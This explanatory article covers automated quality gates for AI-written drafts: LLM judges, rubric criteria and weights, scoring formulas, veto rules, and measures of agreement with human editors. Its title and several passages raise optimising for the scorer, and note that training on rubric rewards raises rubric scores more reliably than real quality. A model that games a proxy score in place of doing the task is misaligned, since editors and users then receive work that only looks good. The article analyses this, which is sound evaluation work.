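# Quality scoring gates for AI-generated drafts: rubrics, rejection rates and optimising for the scorer

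## What is a quality scoring gate?

A quality scoring gate is an automated check that scores a language model's drafts before they appear on a website, in a lesson app, in a document library or elsewhere. The gate publishes drafts that score high enough and either sends the rest back for rewriting or discards them. Publishers of machine-written text use these gates because models write faster than editors can read, and because the same prompt can produce a good draft one time and a poor one the next.

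Like exam marking and factory inspection, a quality scoring gate relies on a measurement that may not match the quality it is meant to capture. A draft is publishable if careful human editors, given time to read everything, would judge it good enough by the standard the gate should serve. How useful the gate is depends on how closely its scores match those judgements.

### The path of a draft

The writing model is a large language model (LLM) that produces a draft from an instruction and often from source documents. The gate applies only once that draft exists, though some systems also check the sources before any writing happens. In *SkillCenter* (2026), which describes a library of written instructions for AI agents, an LLM first decides whether a source document can yield a usable instruction, and sources shorter than 200 characters fail without any model reading them.

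The scorer is the automated system that assigns the score. It is now usually an LLM instructed to grade, also called an LLM judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use one: ask it which of two answers is better, ask it to grade a single answer, or give it a reference solution to grade against. A gate mostly needs single-answer grading, because each draft has to pass or fail on its own. However, Zheng and colleagues expect absolute scores to fluctuate more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

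The scorer works from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. The term comes from educational measurement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require the criteria to be explicit, organised, separable and independently checkable. A holistic rubric uses one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no questions ("Does the draft give a date for the event?"). Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, check word counts and formats with simple rules and use an LLM only for criteria such as tone and depth of reasoning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists ambiguity among the properties that affect how well a rubric works as a training signal. Ambiguity also makes criteria harder to apply at a gate.

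After the weights combine the separate verdicts into a total score, the gate passes any draft whose total is at or above the pass mark. The SkillCenter rubric uses whole numbers from 1 to 5, and its publish gate admits anything that scores 3 or higher. A rubric may also contain a veto criterion, which rejects any draft that fails it, whatever the total score. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) studies gates for software releases rather than drafts, and every criterion in its LLM judge's rubric is a veto. The judge was instructed to accept an answer only if it met all three criteria, one of which fails any answer that leaks personal information.

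The gate then publishes the draft, sends it back or rejects it. Sending it back starts a loop in which the writing model receives the scorer's complaints and produces a new version for scoring. In *SkillCenter*, the improvement loop runs before the final score and stops when a tally that includes unaddressed suggestions reaches zero, or when the draft has used up its permitted number of rounds. This limit saves computing time, but it also matters because repeated attempts can change what passing the gate means.

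### Blocking and reporting

*Vet content quality in production*, from Learning Commons, which supplies evaluation tools to makers of educational software, describes such a gate. Its example is a product that writes reading passages for schoolchildren, where the same prompt can produce a Grade 4 passage on one run and a Grade 6 passage on the next. The company's scorer, which it calls an "Evaluator", grades each passage against a rubric and returns a score with reasons. If the passage misses the grade-level threshold, the software gives the writing model those reasons and a list of difficult words as constraints on a rewrite. The scorer then grades the new version before a pupil sees anything. Customers can set a strict threshold for texts that pupils read alone and a wider one for material aimed at teachers.

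Under the published flow, a passage either ships or goes back for revision, with no stated rule for one that keeps failing. The flow describes intended use and shows how the parts fit together, but it includes no figures on how often a rewritten passage suits a fourth-grader better than the original. Elsewhere in its documentation, Learning Commons leaves the final decision to the customer: "The evaluator gives you the signal, but you decide what's right."

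The same scorers can also monitor output without blocking it. Learning Commons' *Monitor in production* has a team score a sample of its output every week or month and follow the trend. In the company's example, the supplier of the writing model ships an update, and over the following weeks the average passage moves from a Grade 6–7 level to Grade 8–9 without any single passage looking wrong. Low scores prompt someone to investigate, but the passages go out regardless. The score is a metric here, and it would become part of a gate only if the team held drafts back because of it. Two companies could therefore run identical scorers with identical rubrics, and only one of them might have a gate.

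NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, traces this method of factory inspection to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Firing every bullet would have left none to ship, so inspectors tested a random sample and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. A scoring gate also decides what to accept, but it can check every draft because scoring does not use drafts up. Even so, the number of rejections only records those decisions, and treating it as an estimate of the drafts' quality requires further argument.

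### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can pass an unpublishable draft, which is a false accept, or reject a publishable one, which is a false reject. To count these mistakes, editors must also judge every draft, and their verdict is treated as correct. Each draft then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the gate passed it and whether the editors judged it publishable.

The table below fills in those cells for an example gate, which later calculations will also use. The figures are invented. A model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 400 are publishable. The gate passes 85% of the publishable drafts and rejects 80% of the others. It scores each draft once, with no rewriting, so "rejects" here covers every draft that does not go out.

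| | Publishable | Not publishable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate passes** | 340 (correct) | 120 (false accepts) | 460 |
| **Gate rejects** | 60 (false rejects) | 480 (correct) | 540 |
| **Total** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Two of the standard measures are calculated from the columns. Sensitivity is the share of publishable drafts that the gate passes (340 of 400, or 85%). Specificity is the share of unpublishable drafts that it rejects (480 of 600, or 80%). Medicine has long used both terms to describe diagnostic tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies them to LLM judges, with the human verdict in place of the patient's true condition. Estimating them requires cases that both the judge and human reviewers have marked.

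First-draft quality is the share of first drafts that are publishable before any gate or rewriting, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Outgoing quality is the share of passed drafts that are publishable. The example gate passes 460 drafts, 340 of them good, so outgoing quality is about 74%. The gate catches four in five bad drafts, but about 26% of the drafts it passes are still bad, compared with 60% if there were no gate. It also rejects 60 good drafts.

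The percentage of bad drafts a gate rejects doesn't by itself determine the percentage of published drafts that are bad. The gate rejects 80% of the 600 bad drafts, but the 120 it passes make up 26% of the 460 published drafts, not 20%. That 26% also depends on the proportion of incoming drafts that are bad. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the same point about diagnosis, where sensitivity and specificity generally count as stable properties of a test, while the trustworthiness of a positive result varies with how common the disease is. If the writing model gets worse and only 200 of 1,000 drafts are publishable, the same gate, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, passes 170 good drafts and 160 bad ones, so nearly half of what it publishes is bad.

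The share of drafts that pass also doesn't equal the share that are good. The example gate passes 46% of drafts when 40% are publishable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the general case, in which the fraction of answers a judge marks correct estimates how often that judge approves answers. This is an unbiased estimate of how many answers are actually correct only if the judge is perfect.

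The table simplifies real editorial judgments, because editors disagree. Education Week (1995) reported that the scores of two human essay judges correlate at only about 0.50 or 0.60, where 1.0 is perfect agreement. In the example, "publishable" therefore means a settled verdict that several careful editors might reach together. One hurried editor's opinion would fill the cells differently.

Even with a settled verdict on every draft, the score would remain a measurable proxy for the goal. It measures how well a text appears to meet the written criteria, but those criteria may omit something editors care about, or the scorer may misread the text. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Ellis Page used "trin" for a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice, and "prox" for something a computer can measure in its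 place, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The two go together in most essays, but a writer can add uncommon words without choosing any of them well. An LLM judge works with far richer material than word counts, but its output is still a prox in Page's sense, and Li and colleagues call rubric-based evaluation a "structured proxy for verification".

### From essay marking to model training

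Page's project, at the University of Connecticut, began in December 1964. His group had at least four teachers judge each of 272 essays by pupils in Grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features, including the number of commas, essay length and average word length. A standard regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgements. The predictions correlated with those judgements at 0.71. In a further test, the group fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others. Page found the computer's grades practically indistinguishable from those of four human judges.

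That result was less impressive than it sounds, because the correlations among the five judges ranged only from 0.44 to 0.61, which made the human standard easy to match. Page also acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order, so a grader can evidently agree with teachers about as well as they agree with one another while making little use of something every reader needs.

Commercial use came decades later. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) dates the Intelligent Essay Assessor, a program for undergraduate essays, to 1997, and the first commercial use of the Educational Testing Service's e-rater to February 1999. E-rater still used the same general approach as Page's program. It extracted features of grammar, usage, style and organisation and combined them by regression, according to *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*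 (2026).

With large language models, users no longer had to build a formula from essays that people had already marked. They could describe the task and the criteria in ordinary language. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues published a systematic study of LLMs as judges of chatbot answers and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. However, the people in the study were choosing between two answers, and a judge that can rank a pair may still set the bar for publication too high or too low. G-Eval, also from 2023, gave GPT-4 explicit criteria and a form to fill in, and came closer to human ratings as a result, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026).

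According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics served mainly to evaluate finished output until about 2023. Developers now also use them to train the models that write. The rubrics in RubricHub, a collection of roughly 110,000 questions with a weighted rubric for each, serve both purposes. They are first used to filter training examples. Several models answer a question, a scorer grades every answer, and only the best answer above a threshold is kept as a training example. If no answer clears the threshold, the question is dropped. The rubric score then becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards whatever earns a higher reward.

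Li and colleagues used both steps to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench, a test that grades medical answers by rubric. The gain is good evidence that training on rubric scores raises rubric scores, but weaker evidence that a physician would see an equally large improvement in the answers.

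## How does a weighted rubric become a score?

Before a gate can compare a draft's score with the pass mark, someone has to decide what the scorer checks, how finely it grades each check and how much each check counts. These decisions can change which drafts pass even when the drafts and the scorer stay the same.

### Writing the criteria

Rubric criteria can sensibly come from failures that editors have already seen. For example, an editor may remember rejecting drafts that cited nonexistent pages or left the answer until the last paragraph. Each fault is easy to turn into something a scorer can check. Abstract virtues such as clarity, engagement and accuracy are less useful as criteria, because almost any fluent draft seems to have them. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem, "rubric drift", in which a language model writes a rubric from the question alone and the criteria turn out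 generic or have little to do with the answers being scored. Li and colleagues therefore show the model a reference answer first.

Criteria can apply to every draft or only to one assignment. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 writing tasks, each with five criteria written by a language model. Scores based on these criteria agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for two fixed sets of criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar result for rubrics written by people, where question-specific ones were better at telling good answers from bad. But if every draft has its own criteria, a score of 0.75 no longer refers to one standard, which is a drawback for a gate. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets built by AI agents, uses a compromise in which 93 of the 129 criteria apply to every spreadsheet and the other 36 apply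 only where relevant.

The next step is to split compound criteria. "Is the draft accurate and well sourced?" has no right answer for a draft that is accurate but cites nothing. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,100 finance and law questions from Scale AI, with rubrics written by professionals under strict rules. Each criterion must test one thing, be true or false in a way most readers would agree on, and contain everything needed to judge it. Under the last rule, "states the correct filing deadline" would have to become "gives 15 April as the filing deadline". Independent experts who reviewed the criteria agreed with the writers on the validity of 93.9% of them.

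Splitting criteria makes rubrics long. Li and colleagues recommend between 3 and 25 criteria, yet their own finished rubrics for writing and medicine average more than 30. Merging criteria again is tempting because broad ones seem relevant. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged expert-written rubrics to test how measures of rubric quality responded. Merging separate criteria raised the average relevance of those that remained, although it made the rubric harder to apply.

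The scorer can give each criterion a yes-or-no verdict or a grade. An editor can check yes-or-no verdicts quickly, and Li and colleagues prefer them for training because they make it more stable. Grades record near misses, but someone has to decide what a near miss is worth. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for a criterion that an answer meets, 0.5 for one it partly meets, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One answer met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.71 out of 100. The score would have been 14 if partly met criteria had counted as failures and 57 if they had counted as passes.

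Averaging grades also assumes that the steps between them are equal. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), which uses a four-point scale, notes that this assumption is not always appropriate. When grading accuracy, for instance, an editor may care far more about the step from one serious error to none than the step from four errors to three.

A rubric needs criteria for faults as well as merits, because a draft can contain everything it should and still include an invented quotation. Akyürek and colleagues give the example "The response discusses IRC Section 355", which is a fault when that part of the US tax code is irrelevant to the question. Rubrics tend to have far fewer criteria for faults than for merits. The set used in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) has 415 criteria with negative weights and 3,519 with positive ones.

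Scorers may also be worse at spotting faults. Li and colleagues trained one model on rubrics with merits only and another on rubrics that included faults, and the merits-only model scored higher on HealthBench (66.2 against 63.2). They attribute the gap to the grader's low accuracy on negative criteria. This is a reason to check a scorer's verdicts on faults especially carefully, but a gate that dropped faults would have no way to mark down the invented quotation. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, point out that a rubric writer can rephrase any fault as a merit, such as "contains no invented quotations". This rephrasing affects how the score is calculated.

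### From verdicts to a total

With merits only, the total is a weighted average. The gate adds up the weights of the criteria that the draft meets and divides by the sum of all the weights. Faults carry negative weights, and one way to include them is to treat each avoided fault as an achievement:

**score = (weights of merits present + absolute weights of faults avoided) ÷ sum of all absolute weights**

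The absolute weight of a fault is its weight without the minus sign. The score runs from 0, for a draft with every fault and no merits, to 1. Rephrasing each fault as a merit gives the same score. Akyürek and colleagues use an equivalent method to compare categories of criteria, rescaling the points so that the lowest possible total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

A rubric that awards points for avoiding faults gives credit to an empty draft, which contains no invented quotations or dangerous advice. If merits are worth 60 points and avoiding faults is worth 40, an empty file scores 0.40. That is below a pass mark of 0.75, but every draft that avoids the faults starts with the same 40 points and needs only 35 of the 60 merit points, or 58%, to pass. If the faults together weighed three times as much as the merits, the empty file would pass.

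HealthBench avoids this by dividing differently. OpenAI's benchmark consists of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians, and Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out its scoring rule. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Merits that are present add their points, and faults that are present subtract theirs. The rule then divides the result by the points for the merits alone:

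**score = (weights of merits present − absolute weights of faults present) ÷ sum of merit weights**

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which applies the same rule to research reports, explains the choice of denominator. Avoiding a fault adds nothing to a draft's total, so the highest possible total comes from the merits. An empty draft that commits no faults scores 0.

One case from Ravichandran and colleagues' test of their own company's medical assistant shows how far apart the two formulas can be. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician within the first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant earned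 only the 7 points for mentioning fluids and incurred the 10-point penalty. Under HealthBench's rule, it scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12. Under the formula that gives credit for avoided faults, it scored 7 out of 35, or 0.20.

An empty answer would get the same penalty, because this fault is an omission. If the fault were recommending aspirin, which makes bleeding worse, an empty answer would avoid it and score 10 out of 35, or 0.29, under the first formula. *PRBench* also has a rule against penalising one mistake twice, and this case comes close to breaking it, since an answer that never mentions emergency help fails to earn 10 points and then loses another 10.

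For drafts graded on the same rubric, the two formulas always give the same ranking. But they place drafts at different distances from the pass mark, so a team that switches formulas without moving the pass mark makes its gate stricter or more lenient. When each draft has its own rubric, switching formulas can also change the ranking.

A rubric needs a rule for scores below zero. In Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode, a negative score for any answer becomes 0. Akyürek and colleagues and Shen and colleagues average all the scores first and limit only the average to the range from 0 to 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) also allows a single conversation to score below zero. Two answers scoring 0.8 and −0.4 average 0.2 under the second method, but 0.4 if the negative score becomes 0 first. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and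 culture, deliberately keeps negative scores on the grounds that a wrong answer padded with fabrications is misleading and not merely unhelpful. A gate would reject such a draft either way, but keeping negative scores lets editors see which rejected drafts were thin and which were harmful.

### Compensation and vetoes

Suppose the example gate grades each draft from 0 to 1 on five criteria, where a higher grade is always better, and passes any draft with a weighted total of 0.75 or more. Draft A is polished but often wrong, while Draft B is reliable but dull.

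| Criterion | Weight | Draft A: grade | Draft A: points | Draft B: grade | Draft B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.9 | 27 |
| Sourcing | 25 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| Usefulness | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Structure | 15 | 1.0 | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Style | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **77** | | **74** |

Draft A passes with a score of 0.77, while Draft B fails with 0.74. This scoring is compensatory, meaning that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Draft A loses 18 points on accuracy but still passes because it loses only 5 on the other criteria combined.

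Conjunctive scoring sets a minimum for each criterion, and a draft has to reach all of them. A veto criterion adds one such minimum to a compensatory total. If the gate vetoes any draft with accuracy below 0.7, it rejects Draft A. Draft B is well above that minimum, but its total is still 0.74, which is below the pass mark, so the gate now rejects both. Adding a veto can make a passing draft fail, but it can't make a failing draft pass. To publish Draft B, the team would have to change the weights, the grading scale or the pass mark, or switch to minimums alone. With a minimum of 0.5 on every criterion and no total, Draft B passes and Draft A fails.

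According to *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares several medical benchmarks, HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, while PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if every checkpoint passes. The second, conjunctive approach suits faults that no amount of good writing can excuse, but each added veto gives the scorer another chance to reject a good draft by mistake. Suppose a flawless draft is checked against ten vetoes, and the scorer judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the draft passes all ten only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for three vetoes. This is a reason to keep the list of vetoes short and limit it to criteria that the scorer judges well.

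A criterion can act as a veto if its weight is large enough. A draft that fails one yes-or-no criterion and meets all the others loses that criterion's share of the total. At a pass mark of 0.75, the draft is rejected only if that share exceeds 25%, and at most three criteria can each have more than 25% of the weight. In the example, a draft with no sourcing and full marks elsewhere scores exactly 0.75 and passes.

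Aich and colleagues measure this weakness with "failure score retention", the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. In the example, it is 75% if accuracy and sourcing are the essential criteria. If all five are essential, it is 90%, because an answer that fails only style loses just 10 points.

The problem gets worse in long rubrics. Akyürek and colleagues reserve their highest weights, 8 to 10, for criteria "without which the response would fail to adequately address the prompt". Their rubrics have a median of 16 or 17 criteria. If one criterion carries 10 points and fifteen others average 5, an answer that fails only the essential one still scores 0.88. That does little harm in a benchmark used to compare models, but a gate using the same rubric would publish the answer. Failing the essential criterion lowers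 the score by only 0.12 in this example, whereas penalties under HealthBench's rule have no such limit. Under the grading instructions in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), the penalty for a fault should be at least as large as the points an answer could gain by adding more of the merits that the penalty guards.

Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a feature that blocks a chatbot's reply if its score falls below a threshold, by default between 70 and 75 out of 100. The default weights for replies are 50 for harmlessness, 30 for following instructions and 20 for relevance. The documentation gives no formula for combining them and doesn't mention a veto for a low score on any one criterion. If the software takes a plain weighted average, a reply with half marks for harmlessness and full marks for the other two criteria scores 75, which is enough to pass.

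### Where the weights come from

The people who write a rubric also set its weights in most rubrics. In *PRBench*, experts first placed each criterion in one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then chose a number within that level's range. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, uses the same six levels on a scale from −3 to +3. Choosing a level first gives the writer a clearer basis for a weight than deciding directly between a 6 and a 7.

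Expert weights can still be wrong. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with votes on which criteria were essential, cast by a panel of five expert personas that a language model generated for each task. In 10 of the rubrics, about a fifth, the criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. This shows that the human rubric writers and the simulated experts disagreed about priorities, and human panels might side with the rubric writers.

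Small errors in weights matter most for drafts near the pass mark. If the weight on accuracy in the example rises from 30 to 35, and the other four weights shrink in proportion, Draft A falls to 0.744 and Draft B rises to 0.751, which reverses both verdicts. An editor probably couldn't justify choosing 30 over 35.

A criterion's influence on the total also depends on how much its grades vary between drafts. Suppose accuracy grades for most drafts fall between 0.85 and 0.95, while style grades range from 0.5 to 1. Accuracy then moves the total by at most 3 points (30 × 0.1) and style by up to 5 (10 × 0.5). Style would do more than accuracy to decide which of these drafts pass, despite having a third of the weight. The number of criteria can also shift influence from one category to another. A rubric with five style checks and one accuracy check, all weighted equally, gives style five-sixths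 of the total. *MBABench-2.0* prevents this by fixing the weight of each category in advance, so adding or dropping a criterion only redistributes weight within its category.

If experts can't justify precise weights, one option is to weight every criterion equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this idea in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He calls a weighted sum "improper" if its weights come from something other than a statistical fit, such as intuition or a decision to make them all equal. Dawes tried to predict how teachers would later rate 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, using their entrance test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Predictions from fitted weights correlated with the ratings at 0.38 when he tested them on students left out of the fitting, while predictions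 from equal weights correlated at 0.48. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated at 0.19, although that figure rests on only 23 students.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the individual features they had recorded did. This supports the basic design of a scoring gate, which collects separate verdicts and combines them arithmetically.

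Dawes's result supports equal weights at a gate less strongly. He first put his three predictors on a common scale, so that none dominated merely because it varied more, and gates rarely do this with their grades. He also measured how well a formula orders people overall, whereas a gate makes a yes-or-no decision about each draft. Equal weights do well when the criteria tend to rise and fall together, but in the example drafts they move in opposite directions. Equal weights raise Draft A's score to 0.84 and lower Draft B's to 0.68.

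The remaining option is to fit the weights to human verdicts, as Page did with his essays in the 1960s. Hashemi and colleagues applied this method to language models. They had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about conversations between users and an IT help assistant, on matters such as conciseness, the quality of citations and the user's overall satisfaction. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to every possible answer. They then trained a small neural network to predict the ratings of 24 human annotators from those probabilities, using 741 sets of ratings. Some of the network's parameters were specific to individual annotators, so it could adjust for one who marked harshly and another who rarely used the bottom of the scale.

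The network predicted satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4 with a typical error of just under half a point, about half the error of the unadjusted model. Adjusting only the satisfaction question helped, but the predictions were still poor until the other eight questions were included. Half a point is a sixth of the scale's range, far more than the 0.03 separating Drafts A and B. A publisher using such a system would also have to decide whose verdict it should predict, since the annotators disagreed.

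Fitting weights takes data that many publishers don't have. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal weights. The five criteria in the example would therefore need 75 to 100 drafts with editors' verdicts, which is manageable, but a rubric with 30 criteria would need 450 to 600. If the rubric writer makes up new criteria for each assignment, the weights can't be fitted because no criterion recurs often enough.

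### Rubrics written by models

Writing a separate rubric for every assignment takes people a long time, so developers increasingly leave it to language models. AWS's *Rubric Based Judge*, a feature of Amazon's machine-learning platform, generates criteria and weights for each prompt. To test model-written rubrics, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judge pairs of answers with and without them, and counted how often each judge picked the better answer. They used 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding from JudgeBench, and about 10,200 pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) for which people had recorded a preference.

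They also developed a procedure for refining the rubrics. A model reads the task and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones, on the reasoning that a criterion most answers satisfy does little to separate them. The procedure discards any criterion that favours answers from a weak model over answers from a strong one, and any that repeats another. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to about 20.

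| Share of pairs judged correctly (%) | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric written from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric written with sample answers in view | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined rubric, weights set by the model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
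| Refined rubric, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both judges did worse with rubrics written from the task alone than with no rubric, and on JudgeBench they did worse than guessing. Sample answers helped a great deal, but the judges still did worse than with no rubric in three of the four comparisons. Only the refined rubrics were better than no rubric in every comparison.

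The samples have to be good and varied. Shen and colleagues got their best results by mixing answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they replaced Gemini's answers with those of a much smaller model, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 60.3%.

The last row of the table uses weights designed for criteria that overlap. Shen and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−R/2), where R is the square of the rubric's total signal divided by the variance of its total noise. Signal is how strongly the criteria favour the better answer, and noise is everything else that affects their verdicts. If criteria are equally good and their noise is independent, twenty of them give twenty times the R of one. If the noise in every pair correlates at 0.5, twenty give less than twice the R of one. Adding near-duplicate criteria therefore makes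 a rubric look thorough without making it much more reliable. The adjusted weights reduce this double counting. They depend only on how the criteria's verdicts vary together, so they can be calculated without labelled answers.

The choice of weights mattered less than the choice of criteria. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, adjusted weights beat equal weights by 3.3 points and the model's own weights by 0.9 points, the latter being about three pairs out of 350. Showing the model sample answers before it wrote the rubric added 24 points. This seems to fit Dawes's argument that choosing the right variables matters more than weighting them precisely. However, all these figures come from choosing between two answers, not from scoring single drafts against a pass mark.

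Rubrics that a model wrote from the task alone did poorly on JudgeBench but agreed well with human judgement in *WritingBench*, probably because the tasks differ. WritingBench assignments state requirements for style, format and length, and often come with source material, so a model can turn much of the brief directly into criteria. In a JudgeBench question on mathematics or coding, the better answer is usually the correct one, and a model that can't solve the problem will struggle to write a criterion that identifies the solution.

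## How closely do automated scorers agree with human editors?

The example gate's sensitivity and specificity are invented. For a real gate, researchers can measure the scorer's agreement with editors in several ways, and a scorer can do well on one of these measures without catching any bad drafts.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of drafts on which the scorer's verdict matches the editors'. In the example gate, they agree on 340 good drafts and 480 bad ones out of 1,000, or 82%. But a broken scorer that passes every draft would reach 90% agreement if another model wrote 100 drafts and 90 were publishable.

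Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that chance alone would produce:

**kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Expected agreement is how often the verdicts would match if the scorer and the editors each kept their overall pass rate but chose which drafts to pass at random. The broken scorer passes every draft and the editors pass 90%, so their expected agreement is 90%, the same as their actual agreement, and kappa is 0. The example gate passes 46% of drafts and its editors pass 40%, so their expected agreement is 0.46 × 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.60, or about 0.51. Their kappa is 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

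Macro-F1 gives good and bad drafts equal importance, however many there are of each. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the standard formula, which works out a separate F1 for each class and averages the two:

**F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrongly included + wrongly left out)**

For the publishable class, "correct" means good drafts that the gate passes, "wrongly included" means false accepts and "wrongly left out" means false rejects. The broken scorer's F1 is 180 ÷ 190, or 0.95, on publishable drafts and 0 on unpublishable ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test with an automated grader, reports macro-F1 because plain accuracy can mislead when most verdicts fall on one side.

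Precision is another name for outgoing quality, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

| | Example gate | Scorer that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts publishable | 40% | 90% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 90% |
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Correlation compares scores rather than verdicts, and is high when the drafts that editors rate highly also get high scores from the automated scorer. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, giving an LLM judge the rubric raised the correlation between its scores and an expert's from 0.204 to 0.627. Human graders using the rubric reached 0.965.

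But correlation doesn't measure leniency. If a scorer rates every draft 0.20 higher than the editors do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs, yet at a pass mark of 0.75 it passes drafts that the editors put at 0.55. Milder leniency seems common. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judge models with human subject experts on 302 answers. Four scored higher than the experts, by 2.0% to 6.6% on average, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower. Even GPT-5.4's scores differed from the experts' by about 10 percentage points on a typical answer.

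### Translations published without an editor

In *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*, a study from the translation company Smartling, Norris and Yanishevsky (2026) tested whether language models can decide which machine translations to publish without human editing. This setup is unusually close to a real publication gate. A translated segment counted as publishable if it contained no major or critical errors, which professional linguists had already marked. The test covered translations from US English into nine locales, including Greek, Indonesian and Japanese, in logistics, IT, and media and entertainment.

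Norris and Yanishevsky compared three prompts. The first asked how much editing a segment would need (low, medium or high). The second asked for a list of errors and their severity. The third, written specially for the task, supplied the client's glossary, ten similar segments that linguists had labelled, and rules that GPT-4o had derived from past verdicts. Software then tuned this prompt's wording.

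With each prompt, a jury of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged every segment. A logistic regression weighted their answers and combined them into a probability that the segment is publishable. The jury passed a segment if that probability was above a threshold, which Norris and Yanishevsky chose to give the best macro-F1 on a separate set of segments. For comparison, the last row below shows the score from passing every segment.

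| Jury macro-F1 | Logistics | IT | Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing-effort prompt | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.478 |
| Error-list prompt | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.582 |
| Purpose-built prompt | 0.542 | 0.463 | 0.552 |
| Purpose-built prompt, plus two fine-tuned models | 0.577 | 0.461 | 0.552 |
| Passing everything (calculated) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The purpose-built prompt did worse than the generic error-list prompt in all three domains. Norris and Yanishevsky point out that the linguists reached their verdicts through a similar error-listing procedure, which probably helped the error-list prompt.

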